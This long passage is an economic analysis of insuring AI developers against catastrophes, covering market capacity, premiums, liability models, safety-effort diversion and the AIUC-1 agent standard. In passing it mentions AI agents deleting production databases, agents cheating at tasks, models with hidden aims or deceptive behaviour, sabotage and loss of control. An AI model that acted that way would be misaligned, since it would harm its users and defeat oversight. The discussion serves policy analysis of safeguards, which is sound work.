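Trout estimates that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. He bases this on the largest existing policies, which insure airlines and nuclear operators for a few billion dollars each, and on the fact that some companies combine such policies. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe costing in the "low tens of billions" would strain private insurers, but that they could still pay for it.

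One of these estimates is how much cover a single company could buy, and the other is how much the whole market could pay out after a single event. Insurers paid $32.5 billion after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but that was spread across a great many policies. If one AI developer were liable for everything, the lower, single-company limit would apply. The two estimates share a lead author, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

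The industry as a whole has more money than this, but its potential obligations are far larger. American property and casualty insurers, which cover damage and liability, have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Trout estimates that the limits on all their policies add up to $30–45 trillion, about 27 to 41 times the surplus. That is safe only because few policyholders claim in the same year. The entire surplus, with nothing held back for hurricanes or car crashes, would pay for about a tenth of the health-related losses that COVID-19 caused in the United States.

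Price is a separate obstacle. Trout compares typical premiums for existing cover with what insurers told him they might charge if the law required developers to insure against catastrophes:

| Cover | Yearly premium as a share of the policy limit | Premium for a $100 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $50,000–500,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions (liability for faulty technology or services) | 0.3–3% | $300,000–3 million |
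| Catastrophic AI liability | About 6–10% | $6–10 million |

The last row describes conversations, not quotes for actual policies. Trout expects that without such a law, insurers would refuse, demand more than 10%, or exclude so much that the policy would be worth little. He doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million in coverage even with the law.

These rates are poor estimates of the danger. Insurers commonly aim to spend about half of their premiums on claims, so a 10% premium would match a full payout once every 20 years. Some underwriters may think a catastrophe is that likely, but much of the price would pay for reserves and for the uncertainty in their own estimates.

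The largest developers could afford the premium. A $300 million policy at a 10% premium would cost $30 million a year, which is a tiny part of Anthropic's cash but far more than a start-up with a few million dollars of revenue could pay. The shortage of willing insurers therefore matters more than the premium for the companies whose models are most dangerous.

### Crime, causation and collapse

An insurer can predict how well sprinklers will work next year from how well they worked last year, but it can't predict the performance of safeguards against terrorists as reliably, because terrorists look for ways around them. If one developer's model refuses to help a group, the group can try another developer's model, so a safeguard may protect that developer's insurer without preventing the attack.

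An insurer could agree to cover a developer whose safeguards failed to stop a terrorist. Liability insurers refuse to pay people for harm they meant to cause, but the developer did not mean to help the terrorist. Few insurers would knowingly offer this cover, however. Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

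Another weakness of liability cover is that the insurer pays only if the policyholder is legally responsible. If the people who made a virus used two companies' models, a published paper and equipment from a university laboratory, the victims would have to show that one model made a difference and that its developer should have prevented the misuse. Investigators might never establish that the outbreak was deliberate. Trout, who favours regulation by insurance, concedes that it works poorly wherever tort law does, including for widely spread harms and harms with no identifiable chain of causes. If victims could prove their case only one time in five, a perfectly accurate liability premium would reflect only a fifth of the harm, even before any policy limit.

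Life insurance pays out regardless of who is to blame for a death. If a policyholder dies of an infection, the insurer pays whether the virus came from an animal or from a laboratory that used an AI assistant. Private insurers would therefore already bear part of the cost of an AI-assisted pandemic. But life insurers sell policies to families and employers, and have no contract with AI developers through which they could require safeguards. They could still lobby for safeguards or pay for research.

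An insurance claim requires a surviving claimant, a working court and a solvent insurer. A policy against human extinction would therefore never pay out, so the insurer's expected loss is zero however likely extinction is. Trout accepts that private insurers cannot cover extinction risks, but he argues that smaller catastrophes may have the same causes, so reducing the risk of those would also reduce the risk of extinction. That depends on how far the same precautions work against both.

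Insurance could fail well before that point. Insurers invest their premiums, and Trout and colleagues report that the leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500 stock index's returns since ChatGPT appeared. A disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could therefore shrink insurers' investments just as the claims arrived, and even insurers with no AI policies would lose money.

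### Have insurers ever priced a catastrophe they had not seen?

Insurers prefer to set prices from past losses, and there are none for an AI-assisted pandemic or a loss of control over AI. Some conclude that nobody can price such risks. Trout found that insurers had a mixed record with earlier catastrophes for which they had little data.

Before 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, and they hardly reacted even to attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers bore $32.5 billion. Insurers rushed to exclude terrorism or raise prices, and O'Hare airport in Chicago ended up paying more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The danger is unlikely to have grown 275-fold overnight, so at least one of the two prices was badly wrong,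 though the new one also reflected how much of their reserves insurers had lost. Trout and colleagues add that many bank loans required insurance. When cover disappeared, airlines grounded aircraft and developers halted construction until the federal government agreed to share future losses.

Insurers can now buy computer models of terrorism risk, which underwriters have little confidence in but prefer to nothing. Trout also found some evidence that premiums vary with the danger to each sector. The models and premiums are good evidence that insurers can price terrorism risk, but much weaker evidence that their prices are right, since no later attack on the United States has come close to testing them. Because the government would bear part of the largest losses, American insurers have to price only some of the risk.

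COVID-19 allows a sharper comparison because it struck several kinds of insurer at once. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and came through fairly well. They had used records of past epidemics and epidemiologists' models, and European rules required them to hold capital against a pandemic. Insurers that covered businesses' lost income fared worse. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Cyber insurers also paid more than they had expected, as criminals took advantage of the sudden move to remote work.

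The life insurers' success may not carry over to an engineered virus. Their models drew on natural epidemics, but an attacker might design a virus to spread or kill in ways no natural one has. A virus that killed mainly working-age parents, who have the most reason to buy life insurance, could also cost insurers far more for the same number of deaths.

### Known dangers and dangers nobody has listed

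Trout concludes that insurers do well with "known unknowns", dangers they recognise but cannot measure precisely, and fail badly with "unknown unknowns", which they have never considered. He puts nuclear accidents, large cyberattacks and the deaths that life insurers had modelled in the first group, and September 11 and the lockdown claims in the second.

The distinction between known and unknown dangers is useful, but Trout sorted the cases after seeing how they turned out. Business insurers knew what a pandemic was, and everyone knew about terrorism. The insurers had missed how these dangers could cause a kind of loss they hadn't seen before. If we treat every such mistake as proof that the danger was unknown, the claim that insurers price known dangers well becomes hard to disprove. Trout also notes that governments and markets were just as surprised, so a regulator might have done no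 better.

Experts have identified AI-assisted pandemics and loss of control as dangers, and developers name them in their own filings, but an underwriter cannot price a risk from that alone. For a pandemic, she needs to know which model the attackers use, where they get stuck without it, how far the disease spreads and which policies would pay.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to supply those details. It contrasts advanced AI with a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors don't know how often the drug will cause this damage, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. With advanced AI, analysts may not even know which harms to look for. They must list possible events before they can assign probabilities to them, and people tend to list things that have already happened.

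An insurer that prices AI catastrophes from a list of scenarios treats any scenario missing from the list as having zero probability, so adding one can raise the price a great deal. Suppose the list contains one catastrophe, with a 1-in-200 chance each year of costing the insurer $2 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year. Adding a second catastrophe, with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of costing $20 billion, triples the expected loss to $30 million.

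Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has. Under their proposal, one team would write detailed scenarios, and underwriters working independently would estimate how likely each was and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process to move more dangers from the third group into the second. Working through the details could also calm exaggerated fears by showing how many things would have to go wrong together. But people often find a vivid story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely, so the underwriters would need to avoid overestimating a scenario's likelihood because it is well written.

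A small part of this already happens for terrorism. In 2024 the federal terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind speed. An insurer could answer by checking which of its policies fell inside the contaminated area. In the part of the exercise that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the programme did not ask how likely the bomb was. Insurers also need that probability to set a premium, and it is much harder to estimate.

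Experiments can provide some evidence about likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. That result would have supported a low premium at the time, but it is weak evidence about later models. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks coding agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. Biological skills may improve at a different rate, but an underwriter who relied on last year's experiment would be basing the premium on different models from those the policy covers.

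Speculation cannot produce a complete list of AI dangers, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. If a policy covers only the AI failures it names, the policyholder bears the losses from any that nobody foresaw. A broadly worded policy may cover those losses, as business insurers found in 2020, but the insurer will not have charged for the danger or asked anyone to take precautions against it.

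## Do insurers' incentives draw safety effort toward routine losses?

Even if an insurer knew exactly how likely every AI catastrophe was, it would gain very little from preventing the largest ones, because it never pays more than the policy limit.

### What the insurer saves

If a safety measure cuts the yearly probability of a loss L by d, it saves society d × L a year on average. It saves an insurer with a policy limit of M only

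d × min(L, M)

where min(L, M) is the smaller of the loss and the limit. If the policy excludes the loss, the insurer saves nothing.

Suppose a model developer has a $50 million policy and is considering two measures. A filter that stops its model from reproducing song lyrics would halve a 20% yearly chance of a $5 million copyright claim. A weapons safeguard would halve a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that somebody uses the model to cause a $100 billion disaster. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real probability of such a disaster.

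The filter cuts the chance of a claim by ten percentage points, which saves an average of $500,000 a year. The claim is well below the policy limit, so the insurer saves the whole amount, ignoring any deductible. The safeguard cuts the chance of a disaster by 1 in 20,000, which is worth $5 million a year to society but $2,500 to the insurer, because the limit caps its payout.

| Who saves | Copyright filter | Weapons safeguard |
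|---|---|---|
| Society | $500,000 a year | $5 million a year |
| Insurer with a $50 million limit | $500,000 | $2,500 |
| Insurer that excludes weapons | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Uninsured developer with $10 billion | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Uninsured start-up with $20 million | $500,000 | $1,000 |

Society gains ten times as much from the safeguard as from the filter, while the insurer gains 200 times as much from the filter as from the safeguard. If each measure cost $300,000 a year, the insurer could offer a discount large enough to pay for the filter, but it would lose money on any discount above $2,500 for the safeguard.

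The low limit causes this gap. With a $10 billion limit, the insurer would save $500,000 a year from either measure. With a $20 billion limit, the most Trout thinks one company could buy, it would save $1 million a year from the safeguard and have good reason to insist on it. No AI policy on sale has a limit close to either amount.

The formula counts a $50 million payout as ten times as bad as a $5 million one, but insurers may give it more weight. A large claim uses up capital, and regulators intervene when an insurer's capital runs low. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. But even if the insurer counted a $50 million payout as $500 million, the safeguard would be worth only $25,000 a year to it, a twentieth of what the filter is worth.

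Insurers have even less reason to pay for measures that make a disaster smaller. Suppose an emergency plan would let the developer cut off the attackers' access and alert health authorities within an hour, so that the disaster cost $10 billion instead of $100 billion. If the disaster had a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the plan would save society an average of $9 million a year but save the insurer nothing, because the insurer would pay its $50 million either way.

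An insurer that covers many of the developer's customers could have more at stake. If 1,000 customers each held a $50 million policy and all of them could claim after the disaster, the safeguard would save the insurer $2.5 million a year. But the customers can't install the safeguard, and their insurer may have no contract with the developer. The insurer may also have excluded large failures at model providers from its coverage, in which case the safeguard would save it nothing.

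### When the developer cannot pay either

A developer's assets limit its incentives in the same way as a policy limit does. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for. A company with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly as it would a $30,000 one, because it can't lose more than it has.

In his model, a company chooses how much care to take, at cost x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls with more care. Society does best if the company minimises x + p(x)·L, the cost of care plus the expected harm, where L is the harm an accident would cause. But if the company owns only y, which is less than L, it can lose at most y. If it is indifferent to risk and the law makes it pay for any harm it causes, it minimises x + p(x)·y instead.

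The company therefore stops spending on care too early, when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected payments. If a disaster would cause $100 billion of harm, the last dollar spent by a developer with $10 billion prevents $10 of expected harm, and the last dollar spent by a start-up with $20 million prevents $5,000, so more spending by either company would still benefit society.

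A $50 million policy makes little difference to either incentive for the larger developer. The disaster would bankrupt the developer with or without the policy, so the cover creates almost no moral hazard. The safeguard would save the insurer only $2,500 a year, compared with the $500,000 that the developer already saves by installing it.

Much larger policies would give insurers a stronger reason to prevent disasters, but the companies that most need such policies have little reason to buy them. If the company with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would pay for liability that it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. In Shavell's model, a company that could not pay its full liability and was indifferent to risk would buy no cover. A company that disliked risk would buy some only if its assets were above a certain level.

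Full cover would also improve safety only if the insurer could see how much care the company took. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. An insurer can easily check whether the plant has a particular safety device, but it may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators. If it can't, the utility saves nothing on its premium by training them better, and might train them less than it would without insurance, when its own $200 million would be at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, similarly found that compulsory cover tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe care, and to weaken it when they can't.

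Underwriters of AI risks can judge fairly well whether a precaution against routine losses works. They can test a filter for song lyrics by asking the model for lyrics 10,000 times and counting how often it supplies them. No test of that kind could show that a safeguard had cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. So even an insurer with a very high coverage limit would find it easier to reward the filter than the safeguard.

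### When rewarding one task reduces another

Although the insurer doesn't reward the safeguard, a company might still install it for other reasons. Underwriting would draw effort away from the gravest risks only if the reward for preventing routine losses made the company do less about other risks.

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as encouraging curiosity, and spend the time on basic skills. The paper shows that the critics can be right, because a bonus for one task affects how a worker divides her attention among tasks as well as how hard she works. If the other tasks matter a great deal and nobody can measure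 them, a flat wage can be best.

Their employer cares about both tasks, so it has a reason to keep the bonus small. An insurer with a $50 million limit has almost no stake in the disaster, so it has no such reason. If its discounts led a developer to neglect weapons safeguards, the insurer's expected claims would hardly change.

A simplified version of the model shows when the neglect occurs. Let e₁ be a developer's effort against routine losses and e₂ its effort against the gravest dangers. It gains b₁ for each unit of effort on routine losses and b₂ for each unit on grave dangers. The total cost of its effort is

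½e₁² + ½e₂² − g·e₁·e₂

The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how doing more of one kind of work affects the cost of the other. It raises that cost if g is negative, lowers it if g is positive, and has no effect if g is zero.

The developer increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For routine losses this means b₁ = e₁ − g·e₂, and for grave dangers b₂ = e₂ − g·e₁. Solving the two equations gives

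e₂ = (b₂ + g·b₁) ÷ (1 − g²)

An insurer that rewards only the prevention of routine losses raises b₁ but does not change b₂. The table shows the effect of raising b₁ from 1 to 3 while b₂ stays at 1.

| g | Effort on routine losses | Effort on grave dangers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Rises from 0.77 to 2.97 | Falls from 0.77 to 0.11 |
| 0 | Rises from 1 to 3 | Stays at 1 |
| 0.3 | Rises from 1.43 to 3.63 | Rises from 1.43 to 2.09 |

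The same insurance discount can thus nearly eliminate work on grave dangers at one company and increase it by almost half at another. Whether the discount reduces or increases this work depends entirely on g.

A fixed staff or testing budget makes g negative. Suppose a developer has six people to red-team a model in the four weeks before its release. If the insurer wants three of them to spend those weeks looking for copyright violations, only three remain to test whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Computing time and senior managers' attention can be equally scarce.

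Shared tools and skills make g positive. If the developer records everything its agents do so that it can settle claims, its researchers can search the same records for signs of sabotage. Someone who has spent a year coaxing a chatbot into leaking customers' data will probably also be good at coaxing it into giving dangerous advice. Much of the argument depends on how many of insurers' actual demands have this double use.

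The value of g can also change over time. A company can't hire many experienced red-teamers within a month, but it can over a year or two, and by then it may have built tools that both groups use. So a company might divert some safety effort toward routine losses just after it first buys insurance, yet do more work on both problems later.

Even when g is negative, insurance might do more good than harm if the routine losses it prevents are important enough. With g at −0.3, the larger reward adds about 2.2 units of effort on routine losses and removes about 0.66 units on grave dangers. If a unit of effort is equally valuable in either place, society benefits overall. But if a unit spent on grave dangers is worth ten times as much, as the safeguard was relative to the filter, the harm is three times the benefit. Leaving aside the developer's own costs, the change does net harm in this model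 whenever effort on grave dangers is more than about 3.3 times as valuable per unit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A developer could assign weapons safeguards to a separate team whose budget didn't depend on anything the insurer measured. This would bring g closer to zero, but the two teams would still compete for computing time, and managers could still shrink the team whose work earned no discount.

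### How much would insurance change the reward?

For clarity, the example triples the reward for routine safety, but a real policy might not raise it at all. An uninsured developer already saves $500,000 a year by installing the copyright filter, because it would otherwise pay the claims itself. If an insurer takes over the claims and cuts the annual premium by $500,000 for developers with the filter, the developer's saving is unchanged.

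If the premium discount for safety work is smaller than the expected saving from avoided losses, insurance reduces the company's reward for preventing those losses. This is the usual moral hazard. In a company with a negative g, engineers would then have less reason to work on copyright problems and more time to work on preventing weapons misuse.

So underwriting can divert safety effort only if it adds to a company's existing incentives. It might do so when a company has underestimated its routine losses, or when managers ignore a possible lawsuit but respond to an annual premium. Both seem most likely in young companies with confident founders. But insurers would then be correcting a real mistake, and the loss of effort elsewhere would be a side effect.

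Competition already gives developers a strong reason to prevent routine failures. Trout points out that customers notice when a chatbot invents things, and that a developer that solved the problem would take business from its rivals. He therefore expects insurance to have little effect, good or bad, on a product's frequent, small failures. Customers can't tell which developer has halved a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, so competition does little to reward that improvement. If routine safety crowds out work on the gravest risks, competition is probably a much larger cause than insurance.

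Premiums also look too small to influence the largest developers. At the usual rates for insurance against faulty technology, a $50 million policy would cost between $150,000 and $1.5 million a year. If an AI insurer offered the 25% discount that the best cyber customers can get, the developer would save at most $375,000 a year. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024. The discount would be less than 0.01% of that, so it seems very unlikely to make a developer reorganise its safety team.

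That argument counts equally against the hope that underwriting will make the largest developers safer. If a premium discount can't draw their engineers away from weapons safeguards, it probably can't get them to fix much else.

The discount may understate what insurance is worth to a smaller company. Trout says that general liability and cyber policies are practically required to sell to large businesses. A start-up that needs a policy to win a $10 million contract would do far more to satisfy the underwriter than one that wanted $50,000 off its premium. It would also have few safety engineers to spare, so its g is probably negative. If diversion occurs, I expect it to show up first in companies like this. But most of them build products on other companies' models and already do little work on the gravest risks. Diversion would be most harmful in a small company that trained its own highly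 capable model.

Insurers may also pay for safety work themselves. If an insurer hires outside testers to look for copyright violations, the developer's red-teamers can continue their work, though some of the developer's engineers will still have to fix what the testers find. Large corporate customers often buy insurance partly for such services, which can include detailed safety audits and ongoing technical advice. An insurer might also fund general research that no single developer would pay for.

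Competition limits how much insurers will spend on safety. If one insurer pays to make a developer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that developer a lower premium and take the business. Abraham and Schwarcz raised this objection to regulation by insurance in general, and it seems particularly serious for research, since anyone can use a published result. Insurers will also tend to spend on preventing the losses they pay for. New money for copyright testing doesn't take money from work on weapons risks, but it helps that work only where the two overlap.

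### What else rewards work on the gravest risks?

In the model, b₂ stands for all of a developer's reasons to prevent a catastrophe, most of which are unrelated to insurance. If those reasons are strong, the insurer's indifference matters less.

In earlier work, Trout treated judgment-proofness (being unable to pay the damages one owes) as the main reason AI developers would take too little care. He partly revised this view in 2025, when he looked at their finances and concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion in damages, while many of the start-ups probably couldn't. He thought then that Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors, but it now has several times that amount in hand.

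Trout also thinks the theory leaves out too much. It assumes that a company cares only about the money it has now, but bankruptcy would also cost it all its future profits. The people in charge also care about things other than money. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. He guesses that neither would. This is only an intuition, but it is a reasonable caution against predicting a developer's behavior from its balance sheet alone.

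A disaster would also damage a developer's reputation, and probably those of its rivals. Trout compares this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A company that prevents such a disaster pays the whole cost, but its rivals share the benefit. Concern for its own reputation therefore gives it less incentive to prevent disasters than the industry as a whole has, and the public has even more at stake.

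Negligence law can reduce the judgment-proof problem. Under a negligence rule, a company owes damages only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell shows that this can lead a company to take full care even if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, because meeting the standard frees it from liability. A developer with $10 billion would have good reason to install a $300,000 weapons safeguard if a court would otherwise hold it liable for a disaster.

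But courts may not require the safeguard. The law professor Gabriel Weil expects them to ask fairly narrow questions. He explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether she needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. He thinks a developer that had done the standard tests before releasing a model would probably not be liable if someone got round its safeguards to run a huge internet scam, even if the developer's engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

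If Weil is right, negligence law gives a developer a reason to match the industry's usual precautions but little reason to invent better ones. A liability insurer has much the same incentive. It benefits when a careless policyholder catches up with the industry, since that policyholder becomes harder to sue. It may lose if it helps develop a better safeguard that courts come to expect, because its other policyholders would then look careless. Trout thinks this would be a particular problem for an insurer that covered the whole industry.

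Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that liability also fails to solve the problem that rivals share the benefit of any one developer's safety research. A developer that expected to pay for every harm it caused would still spend too little on that research.

Developers also worry about falling behind. Many start-ups are spending investors' money quickly, and Trout thinks their owners see losing to competitors as a more immediate threat to the company than a rare disaster. He cites news reports from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that the leading companies neglect the gravest risks. According to the reports, some had rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or had run them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control future systems more capable than people.

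Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research should have "more" or "much more" priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions, about as many people chose one of those two answers, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that researchers consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. The evidence is fairly weak, because the survey measured what researchers thought should happen, not what companies were doing, and a change in a question's wording can easily affect the answers.

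These examples give no evidence that insurers were the cause, and most of the developers' cover was still silent at the time. The examples suggest that b₂ was low before underwriters became involved. That leaves less safety work for insurance to divert toward routine losses, but makes the remaining work more valuable.

### Has anyone measured a shift inside AI companies?

No published study appears to have measured whether buying insurance changes how an AI company divides its safety work, which is unsurprising in such a young market. Effort could still be shifting toward routine losses, because nobody outside a company could easily see a red-teamer move from testing for weapons risks to testing for copyright infringement.

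*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the AI papers from companies and 12% of those from universities. This category combines work on catastrophic risks with work on routine failures, which are a large part of reliability, so the figures don't show how effort is divided between the two. The study also used two language models to classify papers on testing and evaluation, and they classified only around 15–35% as dealing substantively with what happens after a system is in use. Insurers pay for failures in use, so that share might rise if they come to influence research, but for now it is only a baseline.

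*Whose Safety?* (2026) tracked how the mix of safety papers changed between 2020 and 2025:

| Type of safety research | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how models work | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations, the most theoretical work | 17.6% | 0.6% |

These figures don't show that insurance diverted research from deep questions to practical ones. Nearly all of the change happened before there was much AI insurance, and the study links it to the spread of chatbots and the large language models behind them. The categories also don't separate routine from catastrophic risks. Threat modelling and capability control can include work on weapons, and a theoretical paper isn't necessarily more useful against a catastrophe than a practical one. The figures are shares, so a category could shrink from 17.6% to 0.6%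 partly because the others grew.

Shares of safety effort would be equally misleading inside a company. Suppose a developer has 40 safety engineers, 20 of whom work on weapons and loss of control. Two years after it buys insurance, it has 100, with 30 on those dangers. Their share has fallen from 50% to 30%, but ten more people are doing the work. To show that insurance diverted effort, a researcher would need to know how many engineers would have worked on those dangers without the policy, perhaps by comparing the company with similar developers that bought no cover or bought it later.

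The most useful records would show how many hours of testing each model received for each kind of danger, before and after the company bought insurance. Staff numbers alone wouldn't show whether safety effort had shifted, because a company can keep the same people but give them less computing time or a shorter deadline. Developers could collect the testing records without much trouble, and an insurer could ask for them at renewal. But if the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer would have little financial reason to read the records on weapons risks.

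## Do the controls insurers ask for also guard against catastrophe?

An insurer that cares only about routine losses can still make catastrophic ones less likely if the precautions it demands work against both. In the two-task model, this is the case where g is positive. How often this happens depends on what insurers demand. One detailed public list of requirements is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), also arranges insurance.

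### What AIUC-1 requires

Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as a voluntary framework that companies can pair with AI-specific insurance. A company that wants the certificate hires an accredited auditor. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the certificate lasts twelve months if testers examine the agent at least every three months. Cursor, whose coding agent has been through the process, reports that the tests covered insecure code, unsafe commands and deleted data. Failures of this kind destroyed the databases in the Replit and PocketOS cases.

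LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements in the January 2026 version. Aguardic, which sells compliance software, lists which are mandatory in its guide *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026).

| Domain | Requirements | Mandatory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | All | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
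| Security | 9 | Some | Have outsiders try to trick the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Not stated | Test for harmful advice every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | All | Block actions that the agent has no authority to take |
| Accountability | 15 | Not stated | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Both | Guard against help with weapons |

The 51 in Aguardic's title includes two requirements that AIUC merged into others in early 2026. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the total may have changed again. Some requirements apply only to certain agents, so an internal agent with access to little data has fewer to meet than a customer-service agent that handles sensitive records.

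Only the two requirements on society name catastrophic misuse, one covering cyberattacks and the other covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. LatticeFlow's version requires companies to implement and document guardrails against each, while CompliancePoint's summary gives the wording as "implement or document". Under the looser wording, a company might comply just by describing safeguards that its model's developer had already built.

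Part of the evidence comes from the developer. Aguardic says that a company must collect its model provider's documents on cyber and weapons testing, and calls this "manual but straightforward" because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such material. The company may also install a filter that blocks questions about weapons. An airline seeking a certificate for its chatbot would therefore file the developer's test results and wouldn't need to run its own weapons test.

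AIUC-1 is stricter about false statements. Trout and colleagues report that it prescribes specific safeguards against hallucination, such as filters that check an answer against its sources, and that an agent must pass outside tests to be certified. Aguardic counts six requirements for quarterly outside testing, which cover attacks on the agent, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's job, hallucinations, unauthorised actions and any other risks the company has defined. Few airlines would think to include weapons among those other risks, though testers would have to look for them if a company did.

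The paperwork on weapons could still put some pressure on developers. If thousands of companies need their model provider's test results to get a certificate, a provider that publishes none will lose customers. This gives the airline's insurer a little influence over a company it has no contract with. The three largest providers already publish results, so the pressure would fall mainly on smaller ones. They would only be under pressure to publish results, since Aguardic gives no minimum score for the provider's model.

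Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC and its first accredited auditor, presents the case for AIUC's double role, which is that insurance gives the tester a stake in the result. An insurer loses money if a certified agent fails, while an ordinary auditor loses some reputation. But AIUC also gains when more companies qualify for certificates and policies, so it has a reason to keep the standard easy enough to sell. Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC, disclose their conflict of interest when they compare AIUC-1 with its competitors. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* treats the certificate's worth as an open question that will depend on its structure, governance and acceptance in the market. In any case, the $50 million policy limit keeps the insurer's stake in weapons misuse small.

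### What other underwriters look at

Other insurers' published conditions are narrower. Munich Re's performance guarantees depend on a model's accuracy, and QBE's endorsement depends on compliance with the governance rules of the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A condition like QBE's could therefore address catastrophic risks if one of those developers bought the cover and the policy named those rules, but not if the buyer were an airline.

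Zhu proposes that underwriters treat autonomy as a main factor in setting premiums. They would ask what authority a company has given its AI system, what controls govern it, which actions need approval, and which outside systems it can change. Zhu's autonomy scale runs from chatbots that only give advice, through agents that spend money or alter files, to systems that control machinery. The same model could pose a much larger risk inside a payment system than as a drafting assistant.

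This autonomy scale tracks the risk of loss of control fairly well, because an agent that can't act on outside systems has few ways to escape control. It is a poor measure of the risk of mass-casualty misuse. A chatbot that explains how to make a virus more contagious ranks at the bottom of the scale because a person does everything else, so an underwriter who priced by autonomy alone would charge the least for it.

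Insurers could also rely on standards from other bodies. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three of them:

- **ISO 42001** sets out how a company should manage AI but does not mention hallucinations.
- **The AI Risk Management Framework** from the US standards agency NIST is voluntary. Its supplement on generative AI lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to manage.
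- **STAR for AI**, from the Cloud Security Alliance, concentrates on cybersecurity along the whole chain of suppliers. It may therefore be more useful for checking a model developer than AIUC-1, which has no controls for model providers.

### Nine controls compared

The table covers seven controls that an insurer might want for ordinary commercial reasons and two that developers use mainly against grave risks. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An alignment audit checks a model for hidden aims or deceptive behaviour.

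| Control | In AIUC-1? | Routine loss it reduces | Catastrophe it could help prevent | Where the overlap ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Yes | Refunds won by trickery, leaked data | A criminal tricks the model into giving weapons advice | Testers may never ask about weapons |
| Limits on permissions | Yes | Wrong payments, deleted databases | An agent breaks into outside systems | The limits bind one company's agent |
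| Human approval | Partly | Large mistaken payments | An agent takes a step nobody can reverse | People can't review thousands of actions an hour |
| Logging | Yes | Disputed claims, repeated errors | Sabotage goes unnoticed | A log doesn't stop anything by itself |
| Monitoring | Yes | A fault that persists for weeks | A user plans an attack over many conversations | Staff watch for the risks they have listed |
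| Incident response | Yes | Longer outages, larger data breaches | An agent keeps attacking other networks | No plan can recall a virus or a stolen model |
| Protection of model weights | Partly | Theft of a valuable trade secret | Attackers run a stolen model without safeguards | Most policyholders don't hold the weights |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Developer's documents only | Some cyber claims | A developer releases a model that can help make a weapon | A dangerous ability may never cause a routine claim |
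| Alignment audit before release | No | An agent that cheats at its task | A developer releases a model with hidden aims | Routine tests look for errors, whatever the model's aims |

By a generous count, 18 of AIUC-1's 49 requirements could also help against misuse or loss of control. These are the two on society and 16 on attacks, access, unauthorised actions, monitoring, logs and emergency plans. Many of the others, such as a policy on who owns the agent's outputs, are irrelevant to catastrophe.

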